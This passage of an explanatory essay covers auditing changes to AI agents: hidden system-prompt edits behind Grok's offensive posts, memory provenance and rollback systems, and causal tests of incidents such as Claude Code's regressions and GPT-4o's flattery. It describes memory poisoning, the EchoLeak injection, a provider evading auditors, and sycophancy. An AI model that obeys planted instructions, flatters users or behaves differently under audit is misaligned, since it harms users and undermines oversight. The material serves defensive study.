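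The public repository pointed to a different explanation. On Wednesday, NPR reported that the behaviour appeared to come from the weekend's "politically incorrect" instruction, which xAI had removed on Tuesday. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence available before xAI disclosed the three extra lines late on Friday. The programmer Simon Willison then checked the history of the published prompts and reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people was not in it. He also noted that xAI updated the repository by hand.

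The timing supports xAI's account, since the worst posts came within hours of the hidden change. But the public edit was only a day or two older and pushed Grok in a similar direction, and xAI's statement included no test results showing how much each change contributed. The company did not treat the public line as the main problem. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompt again allowed politically incorrect claims, this time if "empirical evidence" supported them.

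A hash of the prompt file alone would not have changed at 11 p.m. on Monday, but a fingerprint of the assembled text would have changed with the first reply after the update. An alert on unexpected changes could then have reached an engineer that night. The engineer would have known where to look, though not that the new text was dangerous.

A few days later, a related failure occurred without any change to the instructions. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the incident and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about its identity, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact commit. The public history showed this fix, but the cause was in the search results.

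### Published prompts as outside oversight

Few companies publish their prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that Anthropic and xAI did, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their leading systems. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products, which conflicts with the Institute's entry for xAI unless xAI's repository was no longer in use. xAI has since released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, including the system prompt. The release was a single commit, as Willison pointed out, so it has no earlier versions to compare.

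Outsiders have learned a good deal from version histories where they exist. In February 2025, users noticed, without needing access to xAI's systems, that Grok's visible prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI reversed the change after people pointed it out, and that a co-founder said an employee had made it without asking anyone.

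Anthropic's prompts are easier to compare because Willison converted them into a Git repository. In *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (2026), he describes having Claude Code split the company's page into a file for each model, with commits backdated to match the prompts' dates. In September he used an improved version to compare the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 prompt had a long new section forbidding Claude to reproduce song lyrics, and it appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Willison doubts that this was a coincidence, but the diff doesn't show why the section was added. Anthropic had also removed rules against encouraging users to depend on Claude, including one against inviting them to keep talking.

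Investigators can also rerun old prompts. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, by 11 July 2025 the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompts caused the shift. But this method requires a complete published history. The public prompt from 8 July, for example, lacks the retired instructions that xAI blamed for that day's posts.

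Published prompts are often incomplete, even when nothing was left out by accident. Anthropic's page gives one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search off, and its updates do not apply to the API. Willison noticed that Fable 5.1's published prompt no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, yet the model could still output detailed rules for using it. According to that output, the rules came from blocks of text added for whichever features were turned on. A model's description of its own context is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. A prompt also does not explain everything a model does. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, although The Decoder found no instruction to do so in its official prompt.

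Outsiders can test statistically whether a published prompt is the one in use. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) uses a test that asks two systems the same open questions several times each and converts every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The test measures the average similarity between the two sets of answers, then shuffles answers between the sets many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce sets at least as different as the real ones, the test classifies the prompts as different. With Grok 4's published prompt, it correctly classified all 50 comparisons, 37 with an altered prompt and 13 without. However, every altered prompt used the same edit, which gave Grok a conservative Christian outlook, so the result is weak evidence that the test would detect subtler changes.

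This test is harder to use on a live product. The auditor needs the same model running the published prompt somewhere else, which an API may not provide. xAI, for example, also inserts its own text before API requests to Grok. A positive result could come from a different model or even a corrected typo. A negative result means only that the test didn't find enough evidence of a difference.

Researchers are developing separate checks on the model. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses in prepared situations with those a trusted copy chooses. It detected a substituted model in all 630 pairs tested. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the returned text. It is designed to flag no honest provider more than 10% of the time, which is difficult because honest providers run the same model in different ways. A dishonest provider might recognise an auditor's questions and answer only those with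 the advertised model, a risk Chauvin and colleagues raise about their own method.

None of these tests can confirm that the published text is the deployed text. Willison suggested that xAI update its repository automatically with each new prompt it deploys, so that no update is forgotten. In July 2025, though, an automatic copy of the prompt file would have omitted the same lines. The system would have to publish the assembled prompt, and outsiders would still have to trust xAI to run it honestly. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that an answer came from a particular model, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a fairly small model, and that a less demanding alternative needs the provider's cooperation.

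## Tracing and reversing changes to an agent's memory

The refund shop's agent saved its note about gold customers without any employee deciding that it should. A busy agent may write to its memory many times a day, usually without a commit message or a reviewer.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how a typical memory system works. When new messages arrive, the system searches its memory for related entries and gives both to a language model, which writes new entries or updates old ones. Later searches return those entries too, so the model writes new memories based partly on earlier ones. In one of the paper's tests, a model wrote 967 entries from 2,795 turns of conversation.

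This makes a bad memory entry harder to undo than a bad prompt. If the shop goes back to prompt version 7, the €100 limit disappears. But by the time anyone notices a false memory, the agent may have merged it into a summary with several true ones and used the summary to write something else.

### How a customer's claim becomes store policy

Suppose the shop has its agent condense its notes every night. At 02:00 on Wednesday the agent merges the note about gold customers with three correct notes about store policy. At 08:00 it uses the summary to write a checklist for refunds, and it follows the checklist when it pays the €90. An employee then finds the original note and deletes it. The lineage below runs from source to result, the reverse of PROV's arrows:

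```
customer's message, Tuesday                   still in the session log
 -> note, Tuesday 16:00                       DELETED
    "Gold customers need no receipt."
    -> summary, Wednesday 02:00               survives
       "Store policy: refunds need a receipt,
        except for gold customers."
       (also made from three correct notes)
       -> refund checklist, Wednesday 08:00   survives
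          "Gold tier: skip the receipt check."
          -> €90 refund, Wednesday            already paid
```

The agent will still pay the next gold customer who has no receipt. The rule also looks more reliable than it did on Tuesday, because the note repeated a customer's claim but the summary describes it as store policy. An employee who reads the summary has little reason to doubt the rule.

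Keeping a version history for every entry would not reveal the problem. The summary's history contains a single version, which the agent created at 02:00, and nothing in it points to the note. To undo the damage, the shop needs to choose between three records that do different jobs:

| Record | What it holds | What the shop could undo with it |
|---|---|---|
| History of one entry | The past texts of that entry | The 16:00 note, but not the summary or checklist |
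| Snapshot of the whole memory | Every entry as it stood at one moment | All three, by restoring Tuesday at 15:59, but also everything true that the agent has saved since |
| Lineage | The messages and entries from which the agent made each entry | All three and nothing else, if the lineage is complete |

The software has to record a summary's lineage when the agent writes it, because the text may not contain enough to identify the sources later. A summary can paraphrase its sources or combine them in one sentence. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent memory, also warns that a summary can drop an exact date or identifier and still do well on tests of overall recall.

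### Anthropic's memory stores

Anthropic's hosted agents can keep memories in a memory store, a collection of text files that the agent sees as an ordinary folder. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change to a file creates an immutable memory version. The agent needs no extra step to create one, since it edits the files with the same tools it uses for other work.

Each version records whether the memory was created, modified or deleted, and who or what made the change. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, the actor can be an API key, a service account (an identity that belongs to a piece of software), a human user or a session. When the agent itself writes a memory, the version records the session but not who started it. For the gold-customer note, the shop would see a new file, the time 16:00 and a session identifier.

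Anthropic's launch announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, says developers can tell which agent and session a memory came from. But a session can contain a long conversation, and the stored version of a memory does not identify the message that led to it. To find that message, an investigator would have to open the session's event log, which lists the agent's memory reads and writes, and look at what came just before the save. This is practical for one suspicious memory, but for a summary made from fifty, they would have to repeat it for every memory the agent had read.

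There is no dedicated restore command, so a developer rolls back an entry by fetching the old text and writing it to the file again. This is less convenient, but it helps investigators because the restored text becomes a new version, and the history still contains the bad text and shows when somebody replaced it. The developer can also attach a hash of the text they last read, and the service will reject the update if the agent has changed the file since.

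Anthropic keeps versions of a memory entry for 30 days and keeps the recent ones for longer, so the entries that change most often are most likely to lose their early history. A shop that investigates a complaint after six weeks may find that the relevant version is gone, unless it exported a copy. Deleting an entry leaves its versions in place, but deleting the whole store removes them.

Developers can also redact an old version, for example to remove a leaked password or a customer's personal details. Redaction blanks the content, file path, size and hash but keeps the record of who made the change and when. It does not work on the current version of a live file, so the developer must first write a replacement or delete the file. Redacting the note would also not change the summary, because the summary is a separate file with its own versions.

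Agents can write to an attached memory store by default. Anthropic warns that a malicious instruction in a web page or customer's message could lead the agent to save harmful content, which later sessions would treat as trusted. The company recommends read-only access for anything the agent does not need to change. If the shop kept its refund rules in a read-only store, the agent could still write a false note elsewhere, but an employee would know that the real rules were only in the read-only store.

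### Summaries made overnight

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job, in research preview, that resembles the shop's nightly summary. The job reads one memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then produces a reorganised store. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds patterns it found across sessions.

Anthropic's *Create a Dream* says that by default the result goes into a new store and the old one stays unchanged. The shop could compare the two before switching and go back to the old store if the new one was worse. By August 2026, Anthropic also let developers update the existing store instead.

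The job's record lists its inputs, but the documentation doesn't describe any record of which inputs contributed to each new entry. After a dream that read 100 sessions, a line about gold customers could have come from any of them or from the old store. The transcript of the dream's session remains available, so an investigator could at least check what the model read before it wrote the line.

A dream that reads past sessions can restore a memory someone has deleted. Suppose an employee deletes the gold-customer note on Wednesday and the shop runs a dream that night. The customer's message is still in Tuesday's transcript, so the model may well extract the same rule again. To prevent this, the shop would have to leave that session out of the dream or tell the model to disregard the claim.

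Anthropic's memory guide suggests that developers archive or delete the original memory store after moving to the new one. Archiving is much safer for a company that may need to explain the agent's behaviour later, because deleting the store also deletes its versions.

### Google's memory revisions

Google's Memory Bank also saves an immutable revision whenever a memory changes, but the two companies record and keep different things. The comparison below draws on the guides already named, Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, and the field list in its *REST Resource*.

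| | Anthropic's memory stores | Google's Memory Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change | API key, service account, user or session | No field for this |
| Where the text came from | The session, when an agent wrote it | Optional labels, plus the facts extracted before merging |
| How long history lasts | 30 days, longer for recent versions | 365 days by default; developers can change this |
| After someone deletes an entry | Its versions remain for the usual period | Its revisions remain for up to 48 hours |
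| Rollback | Write the old text back | A dedicated command, for one memory at a time |
| Option to turn history off | None described | Yes, for all changes or for one request |

When Google's Memory Bank generates memories from a conversation, it first extracts facts and then merges them with the memories it already holds. The revision stores both the extracted facts and the merged memory, whereas summaries usually leave out the extracted facts. The shop could see "gold customers need no receipt" as a separate fact, alongside the receipt rule the service merged it into. It could trace that fact to a conversation only if the developer had labelled the request with the session's identifier.

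The 48-hour limit matters because the service can automatically delete a memory when new information appears to contradict it. If a customer's claim led the service to delete the shop's correct receipt rule at 18:00 on Friday, the rule and all its revisions could no longer be retrieved by Sunday evening. An employee who returned on Monday would find no record of the rule in Memory Bank.

### Restoring the whole memory

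Both services restore entries one at a time, so someone has to work out which other entries need attention. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took the simpler approach of saving a snapshot of the agent's entire memory after every write. They built the system on Google's open-source agent framework. A pointer marks the active snapshot, and every memory search uses only that snapshot. After a rollback to Tuesday at 15:59, the agent could not retrieve the note, the summary or the checklist, even if nobody knew they were related.

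The team compared this with telling a model to ignore what it had learned later. The agent first processed a whole series of conversations. It was then asked to go back to an earlier point and answer questions as if the later conversations had never happened. The ranges below cover three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LoCoMo is a set of very long conversations, scored on how closely the answers match the correct ones, and MemoryAgentBench gives an agent information in stages.

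| Method | LoCoMo score | MemoryAgentBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to go back; leave memory unchanged | 0.9–2.8% | 0.0–1.2% |
| Give the model the full history and the same instruction | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% |
| Search all of memory for relevant items | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% |
| Restore a snapshot | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% |

The second row is probably a fairer comparison than the first, where the scores are so low that the models may have had little of the history to work from. Restoring a snapshot still did better for every model on both benchmarks. Current models are far more capable than these and would probably be better at ignoring later information, but a model working from a restored snapshot doesn't have to ignore that information because it never receives it.

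ChronoMem was much worse at working out which snapshot a person wanted. Users can ask for a version by number, or they can write something like "undo the update about the Paris trip". For the second kind of request, the system searches short descriptions of the changes in two ways, by matching words and by comparing meanings. It then combines the two rankings by giving each version *v* a score:

score(v) = 1/(k + rank by words) + 1/(k + rank by meaning)

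The constant *k* is commonly 60, so a version ranked first in one list and third in the other scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. A second model then reorders the best candidates.

This process picked exactly the right version for 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo and 33.4% on MemoryAgentBench. The right version was among the top five for 38.9% and 60.2%, respectively. (These figures come from the paper's results table; its text gives higher ones for MemoryAgentBench.) Real requests may be harder, since the team discarded test requests that did not point to a single version. Some wrong choices do little harm because neighbouring snapshots are nearly identical, which may be why the agent answered many questions correctly after choosing the wrong one.

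Restoring the wrong version can also be hard to reverse, because ChronoMem discards every later version. If the shop asked ChronoMem to undo the gold-customer note and it went back to the previous Friday by mistake, the snapshots from Monday and Tuesday would be gone. Even a correct rollback would remove the snapshot that was active when the agent paid the €90, which is the one an investigator most needs. It might be possible to rebuild the missing snapshots from ChronoMem's append-only log of memory writes, but Su and colleagues do not describe how.

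The system could avoid both problems and still use snapshots. It could move its pointer back without deleting anything, or archive the later versions before deleting them. Given how often it guesses wrong, it should also show the user what would change and ask for confirmation. The paper lists branching histories, which would keep both lines of development, as future work.

If the shop restored a snapshot, it would still lose every correct memory saved since Tuesday afternoon. That may be acceptable after a day, but after three months the shop would want to remove only the entries that came from the customer's message, which requires lineage.

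### Signed entries and a rule for trust

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system that records lineage as the agent writes. The system is meant to stop attacks in which someone plants false or malicious text in an agent's memory so that the agent acts on it in a later session.

Every entry in MemLineage carries a digital signature made with the writer's private key and goes into a tamper-evident log. The signature confirms which account wrote the entry and that nobody has altered it. It does not help with the shop's summary, because the agent wrote that summary itself and would sign it with its own key. MemLineage therefore also lists each entry's parents, the items in the model's context when it wrote the entry. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the entry.

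The system gives every item a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust. A new entry *c* takes the worst level among the parents *p* whose weight *w* is above a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

In the refund case, suppose the customer's message has level 3, the three policy notes have level 0 and every weight is 1. The 16:00 note gets level 3 from the message. The summary gets max(3, 0, 0, 0) = 3, and the checklist inherits 3 from the summary. The agent can still read all of them and use them to answer questions. When it tries to take a sensitive action, such as paying out money, a separate check finds that the justification traces back to an external source and can block the action or ask an employee.

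This only works if the shop labels its customers' messages correctly. Ouyang and Hou treat a user's prompts as trusted, which makes sense for a personal assistant whose user is also its owner. But a shop's users are strangers with a financial interest in the refund rules. With the default labels, the customer's message would start at level 0, so the false rule would be trusted through to the payment.

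The MemLineage paper tests its design on three scripted attacks, all of which succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped the attack in which an unregistered writer planted the entries. They did not stop the other two, in which the harmful text arrived through a route the agent accepted or through the agent's own summaries. MemLineage stopped all three. Both the attacks and the agent's behaviour were scripted, so the results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would succeed in practice.

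Another test closely resembles the shop's problem. In one session the agent summarised an outside company's document into memory, and in a later session it read only the summary. With signatures alone, the summary appeared as trusted with no recorded parents, and the agent sent an email it should not have sent. MemLineage kept the link to the document and blocked the email. With a live model, GPT-5.3 Codex, the unprotected agent attempted the action in 25% of 20 trials and the protected agent in none. Zero failures in 20 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 16%.

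A company could also block such attacks by withholding all old memories from the agent. In a scripted comparison, that approach stopped all three attacks but also prevented all four harmless tasks from working, while MemLineage allowed all four tasks. MemLineage's checks add less than a millisecond to most operations.

The weights are harder to get right. Giving every item in the context a weight of 1 is simple and covers every input the system recorded, but one irrelevant external document can then taint a whole summary. The alternative is to have a second model estimate each parent's influence, but this can lose track of where an entry came from over several steps. In one test, the estimate began at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each new entry. By the fifth entry it was 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, which was below the threshold of 0.3. The system therefore ignored the link and treated the entry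 as trusted, because it had no other suspicious parent.

The same thing happens if an entry has no recorded parents. In another test, the agent saved an entry without declaring its source, and the attack succeeded. Ouyang and Hou offer a stricter setting that blocks sensitive actions based on entries without parents. It stopped this attack but also blocked one of the four harmless tasks, which involved a reminder the user had saved directly. This tradeoff seems reasonable for an agent that pays out money, since an employee can approve the occasional legitimate payment that the setting blocks.

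### Removing what came from a bad entry

Blocking a payment leaves the false rule in memory. Once the shop knows the note is wrong, it also has to deal with the summary and the checklist. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says that a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the conversation that supported it has been removed, and lists the reliability of such clean-ups as an open question.

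One set of tests suggests that existing systems do this badly. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted or corrected items in six memory systems, or changed the tools that the items depended on. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent. In at least 92.4% of cases, the agent's next actions still relied on the invalid information.

Their own method withdraws every descendant before trying to repair any of them. In the shop's case, the agent would immediately lose access to both the summary and the checklist. The system then tries to rebuild each item from sources that are still valid, tests the result and returns it to use only if it passes. It would rebuild the summary first, from the three correct notes, and then the checklist, because the checklist depends on the summary.

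Rebuilding everything can be expensive, so the system chooses which items are worth it. It gives each item *i* a value *w* and a cost *c*, sets *x* to 1 for the items it will rebuild and 0 for the rest, and maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σ cᵢxᵢ

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on saving money. It can select an item only if it also selects the damaged items on which that item depends. On ToolBench, a set of tasks in which agents use software tools, this recovered 91.1% to 94.3% as many items as trying to repair everything, at 57% to 66% of the cost.

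This method left none of the invalid items available because it withdrew all of them at the start. That depends on complete lineage. If the nightly job had not recorded the note as a source of the summary, the system would have left the summary in place.

The system also failed to restore most of the items it withdrew. After deletions, it rebuilt 22.4% of the items it considered repairable on ToolBench and only 5.1% on a second benchmark, MemoryArena. After corrections, it rebuilt 45.1% and 33.1%, because it had replacement text to work with. The shop would therefore do better to correct the note to "gold customers need a receipt like everyone else" than to just delete it. The corrected note would also be available to set against the customer's claim when the next nightly summary is written.

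*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes a similar treatment for conversation summaries. The system records which messages went into each summary, and when a user deletes a message, it rewrites any summary that used it from the remaining messages. The paper also recommends including summaries in the model's context selectively, so that one deleted message does not affect everything the model wrote afterwards.

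Ameur and colleagues measured how large that effect can be. They count everything in the model's context as a parent, because the model could have used any of it. If a memory has *f* source messages and someone deletes a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that none of its sources is among them is about

(1 − p)^f

If each memory has four source messages and 1% of messages are deleted, 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, of memories should be unaffected and 3.9% affected. The team measured 3.8% affected. But when the model summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, a typical memory had more than a hundred source messages, and deleting 1% of messages affected 73.0% of memories.

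The shop could reduce the damage by having its agent write notes from a few messages at a time. In the team's tests, memories written this way also led to better answers than session summaries did. The system can rewrite lost memories from the surviving messages, using one model call for each affected session or group of messages.

A narrower definition of a parent would affect fewer memories but could miss some that should be withdrawn. The team tried counting only the three items closest in meaning to each new memory as its parents, but notes that a memory can copy a detail from an item outside those three. *MemShift* (2026) also notes that a list of what a model read only approximates what a memory depends on. When a false rule can trigger payments, withdrawing too many memories is safer than withdrawing too few, provided the system can rebuild those it withdrew.

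Information from the note can survive in other memories even when the note itself is unreadable. Ameur and colleagues planted secrets in conversations, asked the system to forget the messages and then searched all the stored files as an attacker would. After ordinary deletion, they recovered 70 of 71 secrets. Encrypting each item separately and destroying the original message's key still left 67 recoverable, because the model had written the information into other memories. Their system, LinEra, computes each memory's key partly from the keys of the items it was derived from. Destroying a message's key therefore makes everything recorded as derived from that message unreadable, including copies in backups. With LinEra, they recovered none of the secrets.

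A customer who asks a company to erase personal data may want this, but it would also destroy the text that an investigator needs to explain a past refund. It also cannot remove information that arrived by another route. If a second customer had told the agent that gold members need no receipt, that message would have its own key and descendants, so the rule would still be in memory.

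## Finding the change that caused an incident

The refund shop has found two changes that came before the €90 payment: the move to prompt version 8 and the agent's note about gold customers. Either could have contributed to the payment, but the timing alone doesn't show that either did.

An investigator could claim that a given change came before the payment, or that it contributed, meaning the agent would have been less likely to pay without it. The strongest claim is that the change was enough to produce the payment with everything else as it was before Tuesday.

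A version history can show only that a change came before the incident. An activity log may also show when the new text reached the model. To show that the text contributed to the incident, investigators have to run the agent with and without it and compare the results. They also have to test the old configuration with only that text added if they want to show that it was enough to cause the incident by itself.

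### Three groups of causes

The cause may also lie outside the prompt and memory. Ezell and colleagues borrow an approach from aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes that runs from a company's practices to an individual's mistake. Their framework for agents sorts causes into three groups and lists the records that help test each.

| Group | What it covers | Records that bear on it |
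|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, the harness | System prompts, logs of the harness's components, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | How the user defined the task, the tools, the information the agent read | User prompts, outside text such as web pages, tool versions, permissions, stored data and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model's reasoning traces, responses and actions, which also bear on the other two groups |

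"Cognitive error" describes a visible flaw in what the agent did, and Ezell and colleagues do not assume that agents think as people do.

The refund has a cause in every group. Version 8 is a system factor, the memory note is a contextual factor, and treating a customer's claim as store policy is an error of understanding. The framework uses change logs only as evidence about system factors. An investigator would find version 8 through those logs, but would find the note only by searching the agent's stored data.

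EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed hidden instructions in an email to make Copilot reveal confidential data. Without the private records, Ezell and colleagues could use public information to suggest a cause in each group, but they could not tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden command for a user's request or recognised that it wasn't one and obeyed anyway. Those two failures may need different fixes. A reasoning trace might help separate them, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

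Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that deletes a file. The log entry may look the same whether the user asked for the deletion or someone planted the instruction in a document the agent retrieved. The researchers judge that component inventories and ordinary logs do not directly explain why an agent took a dangerous action, and that traces and general provenance records explain it only partly.

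### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes; the model's weights had not changed.

| Change | In force | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model thinks | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
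| Fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium and announced this in the product. At high effort, Opus 4.6 had sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and internal tests suggested that medium effort would be much faster and only slightly less capable. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default, and some reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent.

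The second change was meant to make resuming an idle session cheaper. Claude normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation, so it can see later why it made an edit. The new code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back after an hour, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but gradually lost the reasons for what it was doing, which users saw as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

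Finding the cause of the fault took more than a week. The fault was hard to reproduce because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated internal experiment with message queues complicated the search. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the fault in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff missed it even when they tested public builds. The code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic later gave the faulty pull requests to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

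The third change added a system prompt instruction for Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and final responses to 100 words or fewer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran line-by-line ablations of the system prompt with a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

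Anthropic says that this instruction hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", so the ablation is evidence that the instruction contributed, but it doesn't show that the instruction would have hurt coding as much in an older prompt. Anthropic did not say how many runs the 3% figure is based on.

Because the changes affected different people at different times, the complaints looked like a general but inconsistent decline. A user who switched back to high effort in mid-March might have seen an improvement, then a new problem after 26 March, but only in sessions left idle. Two of the changes were active from 26 March to 7 April, and none were for several days after 10 April. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems.

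A history of the system prompt would have shown only the third change, since the first was a setting and the second was in the code. Outsiders had even less information. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. The audit was good evidence that Claude's behaviour had changed, but session files alone could not separate the three causes, which Anthropic itself struggled to find. InfoQ also reports that a user still found the length instructions in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. A public history of the assembled prompt would have shown whether they were still there.

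Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and continue the line-by-line ablations. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and it will apply model-specific instructions only to the model they were written for. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the agent less capable. A gradual rollout limits the damage from a bad change. It also helps investigators because users who still have the old version can serve as a comparison group.

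### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

The search is harder when the change is in the model. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

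A prompt history of that weekend would have been misleading by itself, because it would have shown only one edit, made on Sunday night in response to the problem. An outsider who noticed an improvement on Monday also could not have told whether the new prompt or the old model had caused it.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested separately, may have caused the behaviour together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Restoring the old model fixed the problem, which is strong evidence that something in the update caused it but doesn't show which part. Anthropic could delete one line from a prompt and rerun its tests, but to test the new signal's effect OpenAI would have had to retrain the model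 without it, which is far more expensive.

Both companies had tested their changes before release, but the tests did not measure what went wrong. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. The company released the model because its standard test results looked good and users in a small trial liked it, even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

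### Searching by halving and by ablation

When many changes came before an incident, the quickest way to find the one that caused it is to repeatedly halve the range of versions being searched. Suppose an agent worked at version 0 and fails at version 64. The team tests version 32 first. If version 32 works, the fault arrived later, so the team tests version 48 next. If version 32 fails, the team tests version 16 next. Each test rules out half of the remaining versions, so six tests are enough for 64 changes. Git's built-in `git bisect` command does this.

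Halving gives a misleading answer when two changes cause a failure together, because it finds only the change that completed the combination. Of the shop's three successive configurations, the agent pays the €90 only under the last, version 8 with the note, so halving identifies the note as the cause. If the agent had saved the note on Monday, the same search would have identified version 8.

A team might instead split the changes into two groups and add each group to the old configuration separately. If version 8 is in one group and the note is in the other, neither test produces the payment, so the team can't tell which group to search next. Delta debugging, an established method for ordinary software, handles this by keeping one group in place while it searches the other, which takes more tests. But *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods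 assume a program behaves largely the same way each time, which agents do not.

Ablation starts from the failing configuration and removes one element at a time. It works for the refund because removing either version 8 or the note stops the payment. It fails when either of two elements would be enough to cause the incident. The agent's summary and checklist also contain the rule about gold customers, so if the shop removes only the original note, the agent still pays and the note looks harmless. The shop would have to remove all three together to stop the payment.

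Testing every combination of changes would avoid both problems, but as with the rules in an instruction file, there are soon too many combinations to test. It is much easier to avoid bundling changes.

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) shows how to separate the effects of changes made together. A revised prompt contained three changes: an instruction to use plain punctuation, an instruction for when the agent's toolbox was empty, and an extra worked example. The toolbox was never empty, so the researchers left out that instruction and created one version with only the punctuation change and another with only the example. With the original prompt and the full revision, they had all four combinations of the two remaining changes, which is enough to find an effect that needs both.

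### The refund as a two-by-two table

The shop can do the same with its two suspects. It sends the gold customer's request for €90, without a receipt, to the agent in each of four configurations:

| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 7 (€50 limit)** | No payment: no receipt, and over the limit | No payment: over the limit |
| **Version 8 (€100 limit)** | No payment: no receipt | Pays €90 |

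The agent pays €90 when it runs version 8 with the note in memory. It pays nothing when it runs version 8 without the note or version 7 with it (the top right and bottom left cells). Both changes therefore contributed to the payment. Neither was enough by itself, but together they were, at least for this request and this model.

The table gives no way to divide the €90 between the two changes, since removing either one prevents the whole payment. It also doesn't show which change was a mistake. The shop may have had good reasons to raise the limit, but the note was false.

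A real agent will not behave identically every time, so each cell should contain a rate from repeated runs. The part of the effect that comes from the combination is

interaction = r(8, note) − r(8, no note) − r(7, note) + r(7, no note)

If the agent paid in 90% of runs with both changes, 2% with only version 8, 1% with only the note and 0% with neither, the interaction would be 87 percentage points, so almost all of the effect would require both changes.

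### How many runs a comparison needs

Differences that large are easy to see, but small ones are expensive to confirm. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks with one prompt and the shop suspects that a new prompt has reduced this to 77%. Statisticians usually plan a test so that it raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference and detects a real difference 80% of the time. The number of runs needed for each version is about

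n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. For 0.80 and 0.77 the answer is about 2,900 runs per version. A fall from 80% to 60% would need only about 80. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

Measuring an interaction takes more runs than measuring a simple difference between two versions, because it depends on four uncertain rates instead of two. For the same precision, a team needs twice as many runs in each cell, and so four times as many in total.

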